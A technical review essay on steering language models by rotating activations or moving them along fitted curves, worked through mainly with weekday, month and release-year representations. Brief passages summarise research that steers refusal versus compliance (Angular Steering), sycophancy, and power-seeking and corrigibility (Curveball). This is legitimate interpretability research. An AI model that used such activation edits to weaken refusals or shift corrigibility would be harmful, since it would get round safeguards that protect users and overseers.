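The neurons fall into six groups, one for each of the periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Neurons in the period-5 group, for example, respond in a pattern that repeats whenever the sum increases by 5, and they write to the plane of the period-5 probe. For "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22, which has remainder 2 when divided by 5. The outputs of the period-5 neurons add up to a vector at about 144 degrees, the position of 2 on that circle. The other groups do the same for their own periods.

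Llama's MLPs are gated, so each neuron computes two values from the activation and multiplies them, after passing one through a smooth nonlinear function. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons compute one value mainly from the starting time and the other mainly from the duration. For instance, in one period-5 neuron, the first value responds to starting times divisible by 5, and the second to durations that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. The clock algorithm also requires multiplying values from the two inputs, although Feucht and colleagues do not show that the neurons follow its trigonometric identities exactly.

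The shortest period, 2, helps separate neighbouring sums, which lie on opposite sides of its circle. Only two of the 28 neurons have this period. Setting just those two to zero shifted probability from the right month to its neighbours.

### Which circle to change, and where

Llama computes with circles, but not with the month circle that a probe finds at "August". That circle identifies the month, and attention carries this information to the last token. The MLP at layer 18 then adds the month's number to the duration, using circles with decimal periods. Later layers turn the total back into a month, but Feucht and colleagues do not explain how.

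Patching the circle at the day or month token is still a valid way to control the answer, even though the model never rotates the circle to calculate it. Changing August to October there changes the number that reaches layer 18, which changes the answer. The edit has to match the token and layer. Any of the following edits would make the answer to "six months after August" two months later:

| Place | Circles found there | Turn needed |
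|---|---|---|
| "August" token, before about layer 15 | Starting month, period 12 | 60° |
| Last token, just after layer 18 | Sum, periods 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 | 0°, 144°, 72°, 36° and 14.4° |
| Last token, from about layers 22 to 25 | Answer month, period 12 | 60° |

The experiments with the first two kinds of circle set the position on the circle to a chosen value instead of rotating it by a fixed amount. Feucht and colleagues did not test whether changing the circle in the last row affects the model's answer.

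Turning the circle at the month token doesn't always turn the later circles by the amounts in the second row. If the prompt says December, turning the circle by 60 degrees changes the month to February, so its number falls from 12 to 2. For "six months after December", the sum then falls from 18 to 8, whereas the edit in the second row would raise it to 20. The model can use all three totals, and both 8 and 20 stand for August. But Llama is more accurate with totals up to 12, so the edit at the month token might work better here.

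These locations and periods come from one model and from questions that count forwards. Mistral 7B, or a question such as "What month is four months before July?", might need a different edit at the last token.

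## How is an activation rotated within a plane, and when does that work?

Each edit in the last table rotates a circle by some angle. Rotation steering does this directly, by rotating the part of an activation that lies in one plane and leaving the rest unchanged. With the right plane and centre, one rotation can move every day of the week to the next, which a fixed steering vector can't do.

### Turning by an angle and setting an angle

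Let **B** be a matrix whose two columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the circle's plane, and let **μ** be the circle's centre. For an activation **h**, the two numbers in

**q** = **B**ᵀ(**h** − **μ**)

give its position in the plane, measured from the centre. A relative turn moves this position δ degrees further round:

**h**_new = **h** + **B**(R_δ − I)**B**ᵀ(**h** − **μ**).

The other operator sets the angle to a chosen value θ, whatever it was before:

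**h**_new = **h** − **Bq** + ‖**q**‖ **B**(cos θ, sin θ)ᵀ.

Both operators preserve ‖**q**‖, the distance from the centre. The relative turn suits shifting the day, and the second operator suits setting it to a specific day.

If a prompt's activation lies 10 degrees past Monday's angle, a relative turn of one day moves it to 10 degrees past Tuesday's, while setting the angle puts it exactly at Tuesday's angle. Setting the same angle twice has no further effect, but relative turns add up. Applying a one-day turn to the residual stream at three successive layers changes Monday to Thursday if the layers carry the day forward in the same plane.

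Two experiments described earlier used operations similar to the second operator. Engels and colleagues set both the angle and the radius in their circular patch, while Feucht and colleagues set the angle but multiplied the radius by ten.

### One turn for all seven days

For a one-day turn, R_δ multiplies a position by

| | |
|---|---|
| 0.62 | −0.78 |
| 0.78 | 0.62 |

Rotating Thursday, (−0.90, 0.43), by 51.43 degrees gives (−0.90, −0.43), which is Friday. Rotating Sunday, (0.62, −0.78), by the same angle gives (1, 0), which is Monday. Every other day also moves to the next, because the rotation always adds 51.43 degrees to a point's angle. Seven rotations return each day to its starting point. The formula calculates the change from the activation itself, so it doesn't need a label for the starting day.

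Gupta and colleagues measured uneven gaps between the real centroids, but these matter little for a single step. A turn of 51.43 degrees misses the next day's centroid by at most 8.4 degrees. The nearest boundary between two days is at least 22 degrees from either centroid, so the rotated activation is still closest to the right day. Rotating to the target centroid's measured angle avoids this error.

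The two weight vectors of a circular probe can't serve as the columns of **B** because they are generally neither perpendicular nor equal in length. Making them perpendicular can distort the angles between days. They also span the plane the probe reads from, which may differ from the plane the ring lies in. Using the top two principal components of the centroids for the seven days avoids both problems, provided the ring is roughly round. If the ring is stretched into an ellipse, a rotation moves points off it, so the program has to rescale the axes before rotating and undo the rescaling afterwards.

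### A bent loop needs several turns

A loop that bends out of its plane has higher harmonics, and each must turn at its own rate. When the concept advances by δ, the mth harmonic has to turn by mδ. For one day, the three angles are 51.43, 102.86 and 154.29 degrees. If the planes of the harmonics are perpendicular to one another, the full operator is

**h**_new = **h** + Σ_m **B**_m(R_mδ − I)**B**_mᵀ(**h** − **μ**).

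Rotating a Monday activation by 51.43 degrees in all three planes would give contradictory results. The first harmonic would move to Tuesday's position, the second to Friday's and the third to Saturday's.

Turning only the first harmonic can also fail. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the second and third harmonics have 52 and 35 per cent of the first one's radius. If an activation starts at Monday's centroid and only its first harmonic is turned by one day, it ends up 0.87 first-harmonic radii from Monday's centroid and 1.06 from Tuesday's. It is still closer to Monday, even though a plot of the first harmonic's plane would show it exactly at Tuesday. How the model responds depends on which of these dimensions its later layers use.

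### Why the centre matters

A ring's centre is rarely at the origin of activation space, since the centre includes everything that prompts about different days have in common. Suppose the ring has radius 1 and is centred at (2, 0). Monday is then at (3, 0). Turning it about the origin by one day gives (1.87, 2.35). Seen from the ring's centre, this point is at 93.2 degrees, which is nearest to Wednesday. The other days fare no better on the whole:

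| Start | Intended day | Angle after a turn about the origin | Nearest day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday | 93.2° | Wednesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday | 111.0° | Wednesday |
| Wednesday | Thursday | 129.6° | Thursday |
| Thursday | Friday | 145.7° | Thursday |
| Friday | Saturday | 148.9° | Thursday |
| Saturday | Sunday | 99.4° | Wednesday |
| Sunday | Monday | 81.0° | Wednesday |

Only Tuesday and Wednesday advance correctly. The results bunch together because rotating about the wrong centre gives the correct result plus a fixed vector. If the true centre is displaced by **m** from the assumed one, that vector is (R_δ − I)**m**. Here it is (−0.75, 1.56), which is longer than the ring's radius. It therefore pushes every day towards Wednesday and Thursday, as a strong steering vector would.

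Smaller errors in the centre are tolerable, but the limit is smaller for longer turns. On an even ring without noise, a one-day turn always ends nearest to the right day if the assumed centre is less than 0.50 radii from the true one. For a two-day turn the limit is 0.28 radii, and for a three-day turn it is 0.22.

A centre averaged over many prompts could easily fall outside these limits. In the ordinary web text that Gupta and colleagues studied, activations for the same day scattered by 0.65 ring radii, and most of that scatter came from contexts that moved the whole ring. Suppose a ring of radius 1 is normally centred at (0, 0), with Monday at (1, 0), and one context moves the centre to (0.5, 0.5). Monday is now at (1.5, 0.5). Rotating it by one day about the usual centre puts it at 87.4 degrees when measured from the new centre, which is closer to Wednesday's angle than to Tuesday's.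 Adding Tuesday's centroid minus Monday's instead gives exactly the right point, because the shift moves both days equally and leaves the difference between them unchanged.

The difference of centroids therefore requires the starting day but not the centre, and the relative turn requires the reverse. A program could in principle find the centre for each context by running the model on the text with each of the seven days and averaging the activations. But a program that can replace the day's name already has the starting day, so the difference of centroids would usually be simpler.

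Rotation works better than adding a fixed vector when the context changes the size of the ring. If a context halves the radius, Monday lies at (0.5, 0) from the centre. Adding the full-size ring's Monday-to-Tuesday difference then gives an angle of 81.0 degrees, which is closer to Wednesday than to Tuesday. Rotating about the correct centre still reaches Tuesday's angle and keeps the smaller radius.

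### Angular Steering

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, made rotation a general method for controlling a model's behaviour. Their main test case is whether a model refuses or complies with a request, and they also steer emotions. The method builds its plane in four steps:

1. Give the model two contrasting sets of prompts, and record the activation of the last token just before every attention and MLP layer, after normalisation.
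2. At each of these points, subtract one set's average from the other's to get a candidate direction.
3. Take the candidate most similar to all the others as the plane's first axis.
4. Take the first principal component of all the candidates, remove its overlap with the first axis, and use what is left as the second axis.

The first axis represents the behaviour, and the second represents the main way its direction varies between layers. Vu and Nguyen use the same plane for the whole model. They give formulas for rotating an activation by a given angle and for rotating it to a given angle, but their experiments use only the second, with target angles from 0 to 360 degrees in steps of 10. An adaptive version changes only activations that have a positive component along the first axis.

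They present vector addition and directional ablation, which removes an activation's component along a direction, as special cases of rotation. They treat only an activation's direction as important, since normalisation rescales its length before the next layer uses it. Suppose an activation has a component of 1 along the behaviour's direction **d** and a component of 1 at right angles to it, so it lies 45 degrees from **d**. Adding one unit of **d** reduces the angle to 26.6 degrees, while ablation increases it to 90 degrees. Addition can only turn an activation by less than 180 degrees, and ablation always leaves it at a right angle to **d**.

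These turns take place in the plane that contains **d** and the activation, and both the plane and the angle of the turn differ from one activation to the next. The equivalence therefore doesn't make a fixed vector suitable for shifting weekdays.

Vu and Nguyen argue that a fixed plane is safer because the plane containing the activation may also include unrelated features. They compared the two types of plane using perplexity, which measures how improbable the steered text is under the unsteered model. The table gives the average and maximum perplexity over all angles for three of their six models.

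| Model | Unsteered | Fixed plane: average | Fixed plane: maximum | Activation's own plane: average | Activation's own plane: maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.6 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 33.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.0 | 8.8 | 17.2 | 3.7 | 33.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 9.4 | 15.7 | 15.3 | 62.2 |

The fixed plane had the lower maximum perplexity in all six models, and the higher average only in Llama-3.2-3B. Low perplexity doesn't always mean the text is good, because repetitive text is also easy to predict, but Vu and Nguyen also report frequent gibberish when they steered in the activation's own plane. With the fixed plane, scores on general benchmarks stayed close to normal at most angles, apart from a drop between 160 and 280 degrees in the smallest Qwen model. These results come from the adaptive version. When Vu and Nguyen rotated every activation instead, the two 3-billion-parameter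 models often produced incoherent text.

These experiments are not evidence that concepts are circular, because the circle comes from the angle being set. Setting it to 0 degrees is the same operation as setting it to 360, so the behaviour must return to its starting point after a full turn, even if the activations form a line or a shapeless cloud. Refusal doesn't cycle through an ordered series of values as weekdays do.

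The method's formulas also rotate activations about the origin, which is reasonable when the aim is to change the direction of the whole activation but can fail on a ring centred elsewhere. On the earlier ring centred at (2, 0), Tuesday lies at 16.6 degrees as measured from the origin. If we move Thursday to that angle and keep its distance from the origin, the result lies at 158.7 degrees as measured from the ring's centre, which is still closest to Thursday.

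### Does the length have to stay the same?

Angular Steering's formula for setting an angle preserves the activation's length if the plane's two axes are perpendicular unit vectors. It replaces the part inside the plane with another of equal length and leaves the part at right angles to the plane unchanged. For example, an activation with components 3 and 4 in the plane and 12 outside it has length 13. Setting the angle to 0 changes the components to 5, 0 and 12, and the length is still 13. *Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) argues instead that the formula changes the length, and that this causes Angular Steering's failures in small models.

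Their argument assumes that an angle of 0 changes nothing. That is true when the activation is turned by that angle, but setting its angle to 0 moves it onto the first axis. Their own method turns the activation by a relative angle, and only at layers where the two sets of prompts have average components of opposite sign along the behaviour's direction. In their tests on eight models, this method's perplexity stayed below 2 at every angle, while both versions of Angular Steering often exceeded 2, especially in small models. This is useful evidence for the combined method, but the comparison changes both the rotation formula and the choice of layers. It can't show that preserving length made the difference, because both formulas preserve length.

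Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested the role of length more directly, in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They first trained linear probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on full activations, on activations rescaled to length 1, and on the length alone. The probes trained on rescaled activations were almost as accurate as those trained on full activations, while the probes trained on length alone did little better than chance. The information about these concepts is therefore mainly in the activation's direction.

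They then steered activations to the same direction but gave them different lengths. At the strongest setting, the cosine similarity between the activation and the concept's direction was 0.7. Making the activation 20 per cent longer than the original reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8, compared with keeping the original length. The effect on the target behaviour varied by only about 2.5 percentage points across the lengths tested, so strictly preserving the length was a poor choice for strong steering.

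Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more room for other information. But normalisation gives the next layer the same input at either length. The effect of length must arise when later layers add their outputs to the residual stream, since an output of a given size changes the direction of a longer vector less.

It is unclear how far this applies to a weekday ring. Aparin and Gaintseva turned the whole activation towards a concept, which reduces the share of everything else. A turn within the weekday plane leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, so there is less reason to expect the same damage. A correct turn can also change the activation's total length. With the ring centred at (2, 0), Monday is 3 units from the origin and Tuesday is 2.74, so keeping the length at 3 would put Tuesday in the wrong place. The turn should instead preserve the distance from the ring's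 centre, though that distance may also need to change if it represents how certain the day is.

### Weaker results in later comparisons

Nguyen and colleagues found that Angular Steering preserved performance on other tasks but often had a weak effect on the target behaviour. They attribute the weak effect to the fixed plane. If the part of an activation in that plane is only a fifth as long as the whole activation, no rotation within the plane can raise the activation's cosine similarity with a direction in the plane above 0.2. This seriously limits a method meant to align the whole activation with a behaviour, but it matters less for weekdays, where the aim is to change a small part of the activation and keep the rest.

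Angular Steering also compared poorly with other methods at reducing sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user whether or not the user is right. *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on three datasets. On average, the largest increase in the share of honest answers was 2.2 percentage points with Angular Steering, 8.2 with adding a fixed vector, and 13.5 with the paper's own method.

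Rotation had large effects, but they mostly reduced honesty. It lowered the share of honest answers by up to 11.8 percentage points on average. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, on one dataset, a setting of −30 degrees cut the share from 39.0 to 3.7 per cent. The directly opposite setting, +150 degrees, also lowered it, to 34.1 per cent.

Chen and colleagues also report a rank correlation of −0.29 between the angle and honesty, which they take as a sign of unreliable control. Rank correlation is a poor measure for an angle, because if a behaviour rises over half the circle and falls over the other half, the correlation over a full turn can be close to zero even when control is perfectly smooth. The small gain in honesty does not depend on the correlation and is the stronger criticism, although it comes from researchers testing a rival method.

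### The missing test on weekdays and months

No published experiment appears to have rotated every activation on a language model's ring of weekdays or months by the same angle, keeping each at its natural radius, and checked whether all the answers shifted by the same number of days or months. The nearest experiments, by Engels and colleagues and by Feucht and colleagues, set positions to chosen values instead.

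Both also relied on a further change. One averaged out the rest of the activation, and the other enlarged the circles, so rotation in one plane may have only a weak effect on its own. If other dimensions still represent the original day, rotating all three harmonics should help.

A fair test would rotate the activation at the day's own token in an early layer, before attention copies the day elsewhere. It would try all six shifts from each of the seven days and score each combination separately. It would compare rotating about a centre averaged over all prompts with rotating about one measured for each context, and rotating one harmonic with rotating all three. The natural benchmark would be to add the difference between the target and source days' average activations, because this moves the activation in every dimension in which those averages differ.

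## What does steering along a fitted curve gain over a straight line?

Rotation assumes a flat, round ring. Real rings are uneven and bend into further dimensions, so a curve fitted through the centroids may describe them better. Manifold steering moves an activation by changing its position along such a curve. Wurgaft and colleagues compared it with straight-line steering on four sets of questions put to Llama-3.1-8B:

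- 49 questions about weekdays, such as "What day is four days after Monday?"
- 84 questions about months, with durations of one to seven months
- 48 questions that move one or two letters along the alphabet
- 909 questions about ages, in which Bob is up to ten years older than Alice.

Weekdays and months are cycles, while letters and ages run from one end to the other.

### Fitting the curve and following it

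The curve for each task comes from five steps:

1. Run every prompt and store the activation of the last token at layer 28.
2. Reduce these activations to their top 64 principal components.
3. Average the activations of all prompts with the same correct answer. "Two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both contribute to the Wednesday centroid.
4. Give each centroid an intrinsic coordinate u. For weekdays and months, this is its angle in the plane of the top two components. For letters and ages, it is the value's place in the sequence.
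5. Fit a cubic spline s(u), a chain of cubic pieces that join smoothly, through all the centroids. For the two cycles, the end also joins the start.

These centroids represent answers, so the weekday curve is the answer ring that Feucht and colleagues could find at the last token only from about layer 22. They had not tested whether changing that ring changes the answer. Wurgaft and colleagues did so by moving between pairs of centroids, **c**_a and **c**_b, along two paths:

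- straight: (1 − t)**c**_a + t**c**_b
- curved: s((1 − t)u_a + t u_b).

Each path passes through 50 points as t goes from 0 to 1. At each point, the new activation replaced the old one and the remaining layers ran on it. The output was averaged over 16 prompts.

On an ideal ring, the midpoint of the curved path from Monday to Thursday is at the full radius, while the midpoint of the straight line is at only 0.22 of the radius.

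The two methods also differed in that the curved path overwrote only the 64 components of the prompt's activation, while the straight path overwrote all of it. This shouldn't matter for the 49 weekday prompts or the 48 letter prompts, because each set can vary in at most 48 directions and the 64 components capture all of that variation. With the 909 prompts about ages, the difference could have given the curved path an advantage.

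### A second curve, for the outputs

To judge the results, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted another curve to the model's ordinary outputs. For weekdays, each output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens combined. They averaged these lists over prompts with the same answer, took the square root of each probability, and then fitted the curve.

Because the probabilities in each list add up to 1, their square roots are the coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 1. The straight-line distance between two such points, divided by √2, is the Hellinger distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. A spline through points on a sphere would normally leave its surface, so they fitted the spline on a plane touching the sphere and projected it back onto the sphere.

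The weekday outputs also form a loop. When the model answers Monday, it gives Sunday and Tuesday more probability than Thursday. The first two columns below give the correlation between distances in activation space and distances along this output curve, with activation distance measured either along the fitted curve or in a straight line. The last two give the "energy" of the steered paths, explained below, for which lower is better.

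| Task | Correlation, along curve | Correlation, straight line | Energy, curved path | Energy, straight path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The correlations of 0.999 are less impressive than they look. Wurgaft and colleagues supplied the alphabetical order in which both curves pass through the letters. If the steps along each curve are roughly equal, both distances between two letters are roughly proportional to how far apart the letters are in the alphabet, and the correlation will be close to 1 whatever shape the curves have. Two curves that passed through the letters in the same scrambled order would probably also have a high correlation.

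The straight-line correlations are more informative for the cycles. On a flat, even ring, straight-line distance would still correlate at about 0.98 with distance around the ring. The observed correlations of 0.89 for weekdays and 0.53 for months suggest that these loops, especially the one for months, are uneven or bend well out of a plane.

### Jumps on the straight path

On the curved path from Monday to Thursday, probability moves steadily to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. On straight paths, it can jump between non-neighbouring values, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation". Near the middle of a straight path, tokens unrelated to the concept sometimes receive more total probability than any single value of the concept.

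The energy measures how far the outputs on a path stray from the output curve. At each point, Wurgaft and colleagues compare the steered output p with the nearest distribution q on the curve, using the Bhattacharyya distance,

d = −log Σ √(p_i q_i).

For instance, suppose the steered output gives Monday and Thursday a probability of 0.5 each, and the nearest natural output gives Monday a probability of 1. The sum is then √0.5 ≈ 0.71, and the distance is 0.35. Identical distributions have a distance of 0.

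In all four tasks, the curved path had significantly lower energy, by a factor of 2.8 on average. The absolute values show how much of a typical straight path is unnatural. The main text defines energy as an integral along the path, which would make it an average distance, while the appendix describes a sum over the 50 points. The sum fits the figures better, because an average of 13.49 for ages would mean the steered outputs had almost nothing in common with natural ones.

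If the figures are sums, the straight weekday path's energy of 0.93 can include fewer than three points as far off as the half-and-half example. The average distance per point is then 0.019 on the straight path and 0.007 on the curved one. So most points on the straight path give fairly ordinary outputs, and the unusual ones are probably confined to a short stretch near the middle. This fits a chord's geometry, since it stays closest to its two end days for most of its length. For ages, the average is 0.27 on the straight path and 0.10 on the curved one, so even the curved path strays noticeably from ordinary outputs.

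### Working back from the outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse. They chose 20 evenly spaced distributions along the output curve and searched for activations that would make the model produce them. The search started with a straight path and bent it by adjusting ten control points to reduce the squared Hellinger distance between the model's outputs and the targets.

The search did not use the activation curve, yet it moved the path towards that curve. To measure how closely the two matched, Wurgaft and colleagues calculated an R² from the distance between each point on the path and the nearest point on the curve. They did the same for the straight line.

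| Task | R², optimised path | R², straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

This is better evidence than the forward test that the curve matters to the model, because the outputs guided the search. The evidence is weaker for months, letters and ages, where the search also included a small penalty on activations whose length strayed from a steady change between the lengths of the two endpoints. Activations on a straight path between endpoints in different directions are always shorter than this steady change would give, so the penalty itself pushes the path outwards. The weekday search had no such penalty, so the outputs alone guided it.

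The match is also only partial, especially for ages. Different activations can produce nearly the same output, so an optimised path need not lie exactly on the curve. The search used only the first 32 components, while the curve it was compared with uses all 64.

### Steering as a choice of metric

Wurgaft and colleagues use these results to recast steering as a choice of metric, meaning a rule that assigns a length to each small step in activation space. Under a metric **G**, a small step **d** from the point **h** has length √(**d**ᵀ**G**(**h**)**d**). Steering then takes the shortest path between the two endpoints, known as a geodesic. They describe three such rules:

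- Under the flat metric, a step has the same length everywhere, so the shortest path is a straight line.
- Under the density metric, steps are short where natural activations are common and long where they are rare, so the shortest path follows the fitted curve.
- Under the pullback metric, the length of a step depends on how much it changes the output, so the shortest path gives the most direct change in behaviour along the output curve.

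The density metric multiplies the ordinary squared length at each point by 1/(αρ + β), where ρ measures how common activations are near that point and α and β are constants. Suppose ρ is 1 on a ring and 0 elsewhere, with α = 1 and β = 0.01. A step off the ring then counts as about ten times as long as the same step on it. The route round the ring from January to July is 1.57 times as long as the straight line in ordinary distance, but much shorter under this metric.

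Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, take the same view and show that straight and spline steering both follow shortest paths under particular metrics. This framework makes each method's assumptions explicit. The density metric assumes that steering should avoid rare activations, although the model might handle some of them well. The reverse test is relevant here because it uses outputs rather than density, and the two give similar but not identical paths.

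### A grid, a cylinder and a car

A concept with two coordinates needs a surface instead of a curve. Wurgaft and colleagues created such a concept by assigning unrelated nouns to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid and giving Llama-3.1-8B a sequence of 2,048 nouns from a random walk between neighbouring squares. Earlier work had shown that a model's activations come to reflect the layout of such a grid. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a smooth surface to the activations, using each noun's row and column as its coordinates.

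Moving along one coordinate shifted the model's predictions across the grid in order and had little effect on the other coordinate. Steering in a straight line again made the predictions jump. Distance along the activation surface had a correlation of 0.99 with distance on the output surface, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distance. On a larger 9 × 9 cylinder, which has one cyclic coordinate, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.81.

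A second coordinate also appears for weekdays when questions use longer durations. In Llama-3.1-70B, Wurgaft and colleagues grouped the centroids by duration, from 1–5 days up to 16–20 days, and found a stack of rings shaped like a curved cylinder. They steered around the rings for durations of up to 15 days. The days stayed in order, but the model's answers grew less certain from one ring to the next. A curve that averages over durations does not capture this coordinate.

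The last test used a small network trained to predict video frames of Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley. The activations for the car's position form a curve that folds back on itself, so positions at the left-hand wall and near the goal have similar activations. When Wurgaft and colleagues steered along the curve, the predicted frames showed the car moving smoothly up the hill. When they steered along a straight line, the car became blurred or ambiguously placed, then jumped to its destination.

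These frames are better evidence than the accompanying correlations, which were 0.99 along the curve and 0.06 along a straight line. For this network, the "behaviour" in the correlation is a set of probabilities calculated from the activation's distance from the average activation for each position. Both sides of the comparison come from the same activations, so some agreement is built in.

### Steering a model's belief about a mean

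*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) studied a case in which an intermediate value has an exact meaning. Llama-3.2-1B was given lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that distribution. As the mean varied from 300 to 700 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, the model's activations traced a curve.

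Suppose we want to change a model's belief about a distribution's mean from 300 to 500 while keeping the standard deviation at 100. Straight-line steering that uses only the centroids for 300 and 700 adds half the difference between them. Sarfati and colleagues found that this made the distribution much wider than intended by the time the mean reached 500. Steering along a spline through the intermediate centroids moved the mean while keeping the standard deviation close to 100.

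Curvature alone doesn't explain why the distribution widens. The activations came from the last layer, and the model computes its scores from them with only a normalisation and a linear map. If the scores were exactly the logarithms of two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, averaging them would give a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and that same standard deviation. The widening must come from the normalisation or from scores that differ from those logarithms, perhaps in the tails, where training does little to make the model accurate.

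Sarfati and colleagues also tried steering with reading directions. They trained a classifier with a separate direction for each of nine means, fitted a smooth curve through these directions, and used the curve to choose the steering direction for each target. This kept the standard deviation steady only for means between about 300 and 500. Steering with a single direction, the difference between the directions for 700 and 300, again pushed the output away from the intended distributions.

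Adding the curve for the mean to the curve for the standard deviation did not reproduce the activations for arbitrary pairs of values, so a method that controls both needs a surface fitted to combinations of them, as on the grid. Sarfati and colleagues note that their results so far cover only numerical prompts.

### Moving release years along a curve

Modell tested whether points on a curve could change when Llama 2-7b thinks a song, film or book came out. The Manifold Probe had already supplied a curve φ(z) for the release year z, and Modell used its first three dimensions. The steering step adds a multiple of the curve's position to the activation at the last token of the title:

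**x**_new = **x** + α φ(z), with α = 100.

The test covered 1,400 works, 200 from each decade, and used target years from 1950 to 2020 at every layer. An intervention's score was the probability that the model would complete a sentence about the work's release date with a year within two years of the target.

The scores peaked at layer 8 or 14, depending on the decade of the work, and the best layer also depended strongly on the target year. The scores fell sharply after layer 15 and reached the unsteered level by layer 20. Except for targets in the 1950s, steering hardly changed the probability that the model would answer with a year at all. So the probe's curve in the earlier layers has some influence on the model's answer.

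However, this procedure doesn't keep activations on the curve. It doesn't remove the original year, and by Modell's formulas φ(z) is already as large as the average change associated with year z, so multiplying it by 100 pushes the activation far beyond any natural position, as do the long fixed vectors that can force a weekday. The experiment tests whether the directions from the curve's centre to its points identify years. Modell reports no comparison with a straight line, so the result can't show that the bends in the curve improve steering.

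### Curveball steering

Raval and colleagues apply curved steering to behaviours with only two labelled classes, such as power-seeking and its absence. Their method, Curveball steering, needs no ordered series of values. It uses kernel principal component analysis, which finds the main components of the data after adding non-linear combinations of the original numbers, here products of up to two or three of them. A straight step among these components is generally a curved one in the original activation space. The method has four steps:

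1. Convert the activation to its kernel components.
2. Add a multiple of the direction from one class's average to the other's.
3. Convert the result back to an activation, which is possible only approximately.
4. Add back whatever part of the original activation the conversion had lost.

The same step in kernel space changes different activations by different amounts and in different directions. A fixed vector fails on a ring because it changes every activation in the same way. The kernel method removes that restriction, but Raval and colleagues did not test it on cyclic concepts.

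They first tried it on artificial data, with two classes on patches of a sphere. It performed about as well as straight-line steering on nearly flat patches, but on strongly curved ones it kept the steered points about three times closer to the surface. The results for two small language models, Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini, are more mixed. The first four rows below give the largest increase, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing the answer that shows the behaviour. The last four give the increase in the score out of 100 that a judge model gave the generated text.

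| Target | Llama, Curveball | Llama, straight | Phi, Curveball | Phi, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

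Curveball steering beat straight-line steering in seven of the eight comparisons on multiple-choice questions, but in only three of the eight on open-ended text, with one tie. These results don't support the paper's claim that it consistently outperforms straight-line steering. Straight-line steering also barely changed Phi's behavior on the multiple-choice questions, so some of the large gains there may reflect a weak baseline.

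Raval and colleagues argue that curvature explains the gains. To support this, they train autoencoders on the activations and compute the ratio of the shortest path's length between two points to the straight-line distance between them. However, their printed formula measures the path in activation space and the straight line in the autoencoder's compressed code. If the autoencoder merely shrank a flat space by a factor of five, the ratio would be 5. A ratio above 1 is therefore weak evidence of curvature unless the two scales have been matched.

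### How much of the gain comes from the curve?

In the weekday experiment, the straight and curved paths start and end at the same centroids, so the curve helps only at the points in between. If the aim is just to set the answer to Thursday, both methods end at Thursday's centroid and the curve has no advantage.

Even there, the benefit depends on how far apart the endpoints are. If the days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, the arc is 1.03 times as long as the chord for neighbouring days, 1.15 times for days two apart and 1.38 times for days three apart. *PersonaManifold* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the personas a language model can adopt. The curved and straight paths almost coincide where the surface is nearly flat, and the paper recommends the ratio of their lengths as a guide to when the curved path will help.

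The curved path also uses more information in these comparisons. Its spline passes through the centroids for Tuesday and Wednesday, while the straight path from Monday to Thursday uses only the two endpoints. A fairer comparison would use a chain of short additions through Tuesday and Wednesday, which stays close to the ring and so might avoid most of the jumps. Neither Wurgaft and colleagues nor Sarfati and colleagues report such a comparison. Much of the gain could therefore come from using the intermediate centroids, rather than from the smooth curve between them.

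The energy measure favours the curved path for a related reason. The output curve runs through the model's average outputs for Tuesday and Wednesday, and the curved path passes through the activation centroids for those days, so its energy should be close to zero at each centroid. Low energy means that a steered output resembles an ordinary answer to one of the task's questions. The experiments looked only at the next token, so they don't show how steering affects longer text or the model's other abilities.

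Whether a steered output resembles ordinary outputs also depends on which outputs count as ordinary. Sarfati and colleagues gave their model 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, then switched to numbers with a mean of 700. Without steering, the model's predicted distribution became much wider after the switch and took about 300 more numbers to narrow again. A wide distribution is a natural response to conflicting evidence, even though it lies far from the curve for a fixed standard deviation. A researcher who wants the model to be unsure between two values might prefer an output that the energy measure would penalise.

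The weekday experiments also don't solve the problem of shifting every answer by the same amount. Wurgaft and colleagues started each path from a centroid and overwrote the answer the prompt would have produced. To move every prompt's answer one day later, a program would have to estimate each activation's position on the curve, advance that position by one day, and add the difference between the two points to the activation. That should work on a bent or uneven ring, but errors in the estimated position would carry over into the result. Layer 28 is close to the output, and the curve may matter less in earlier layers.

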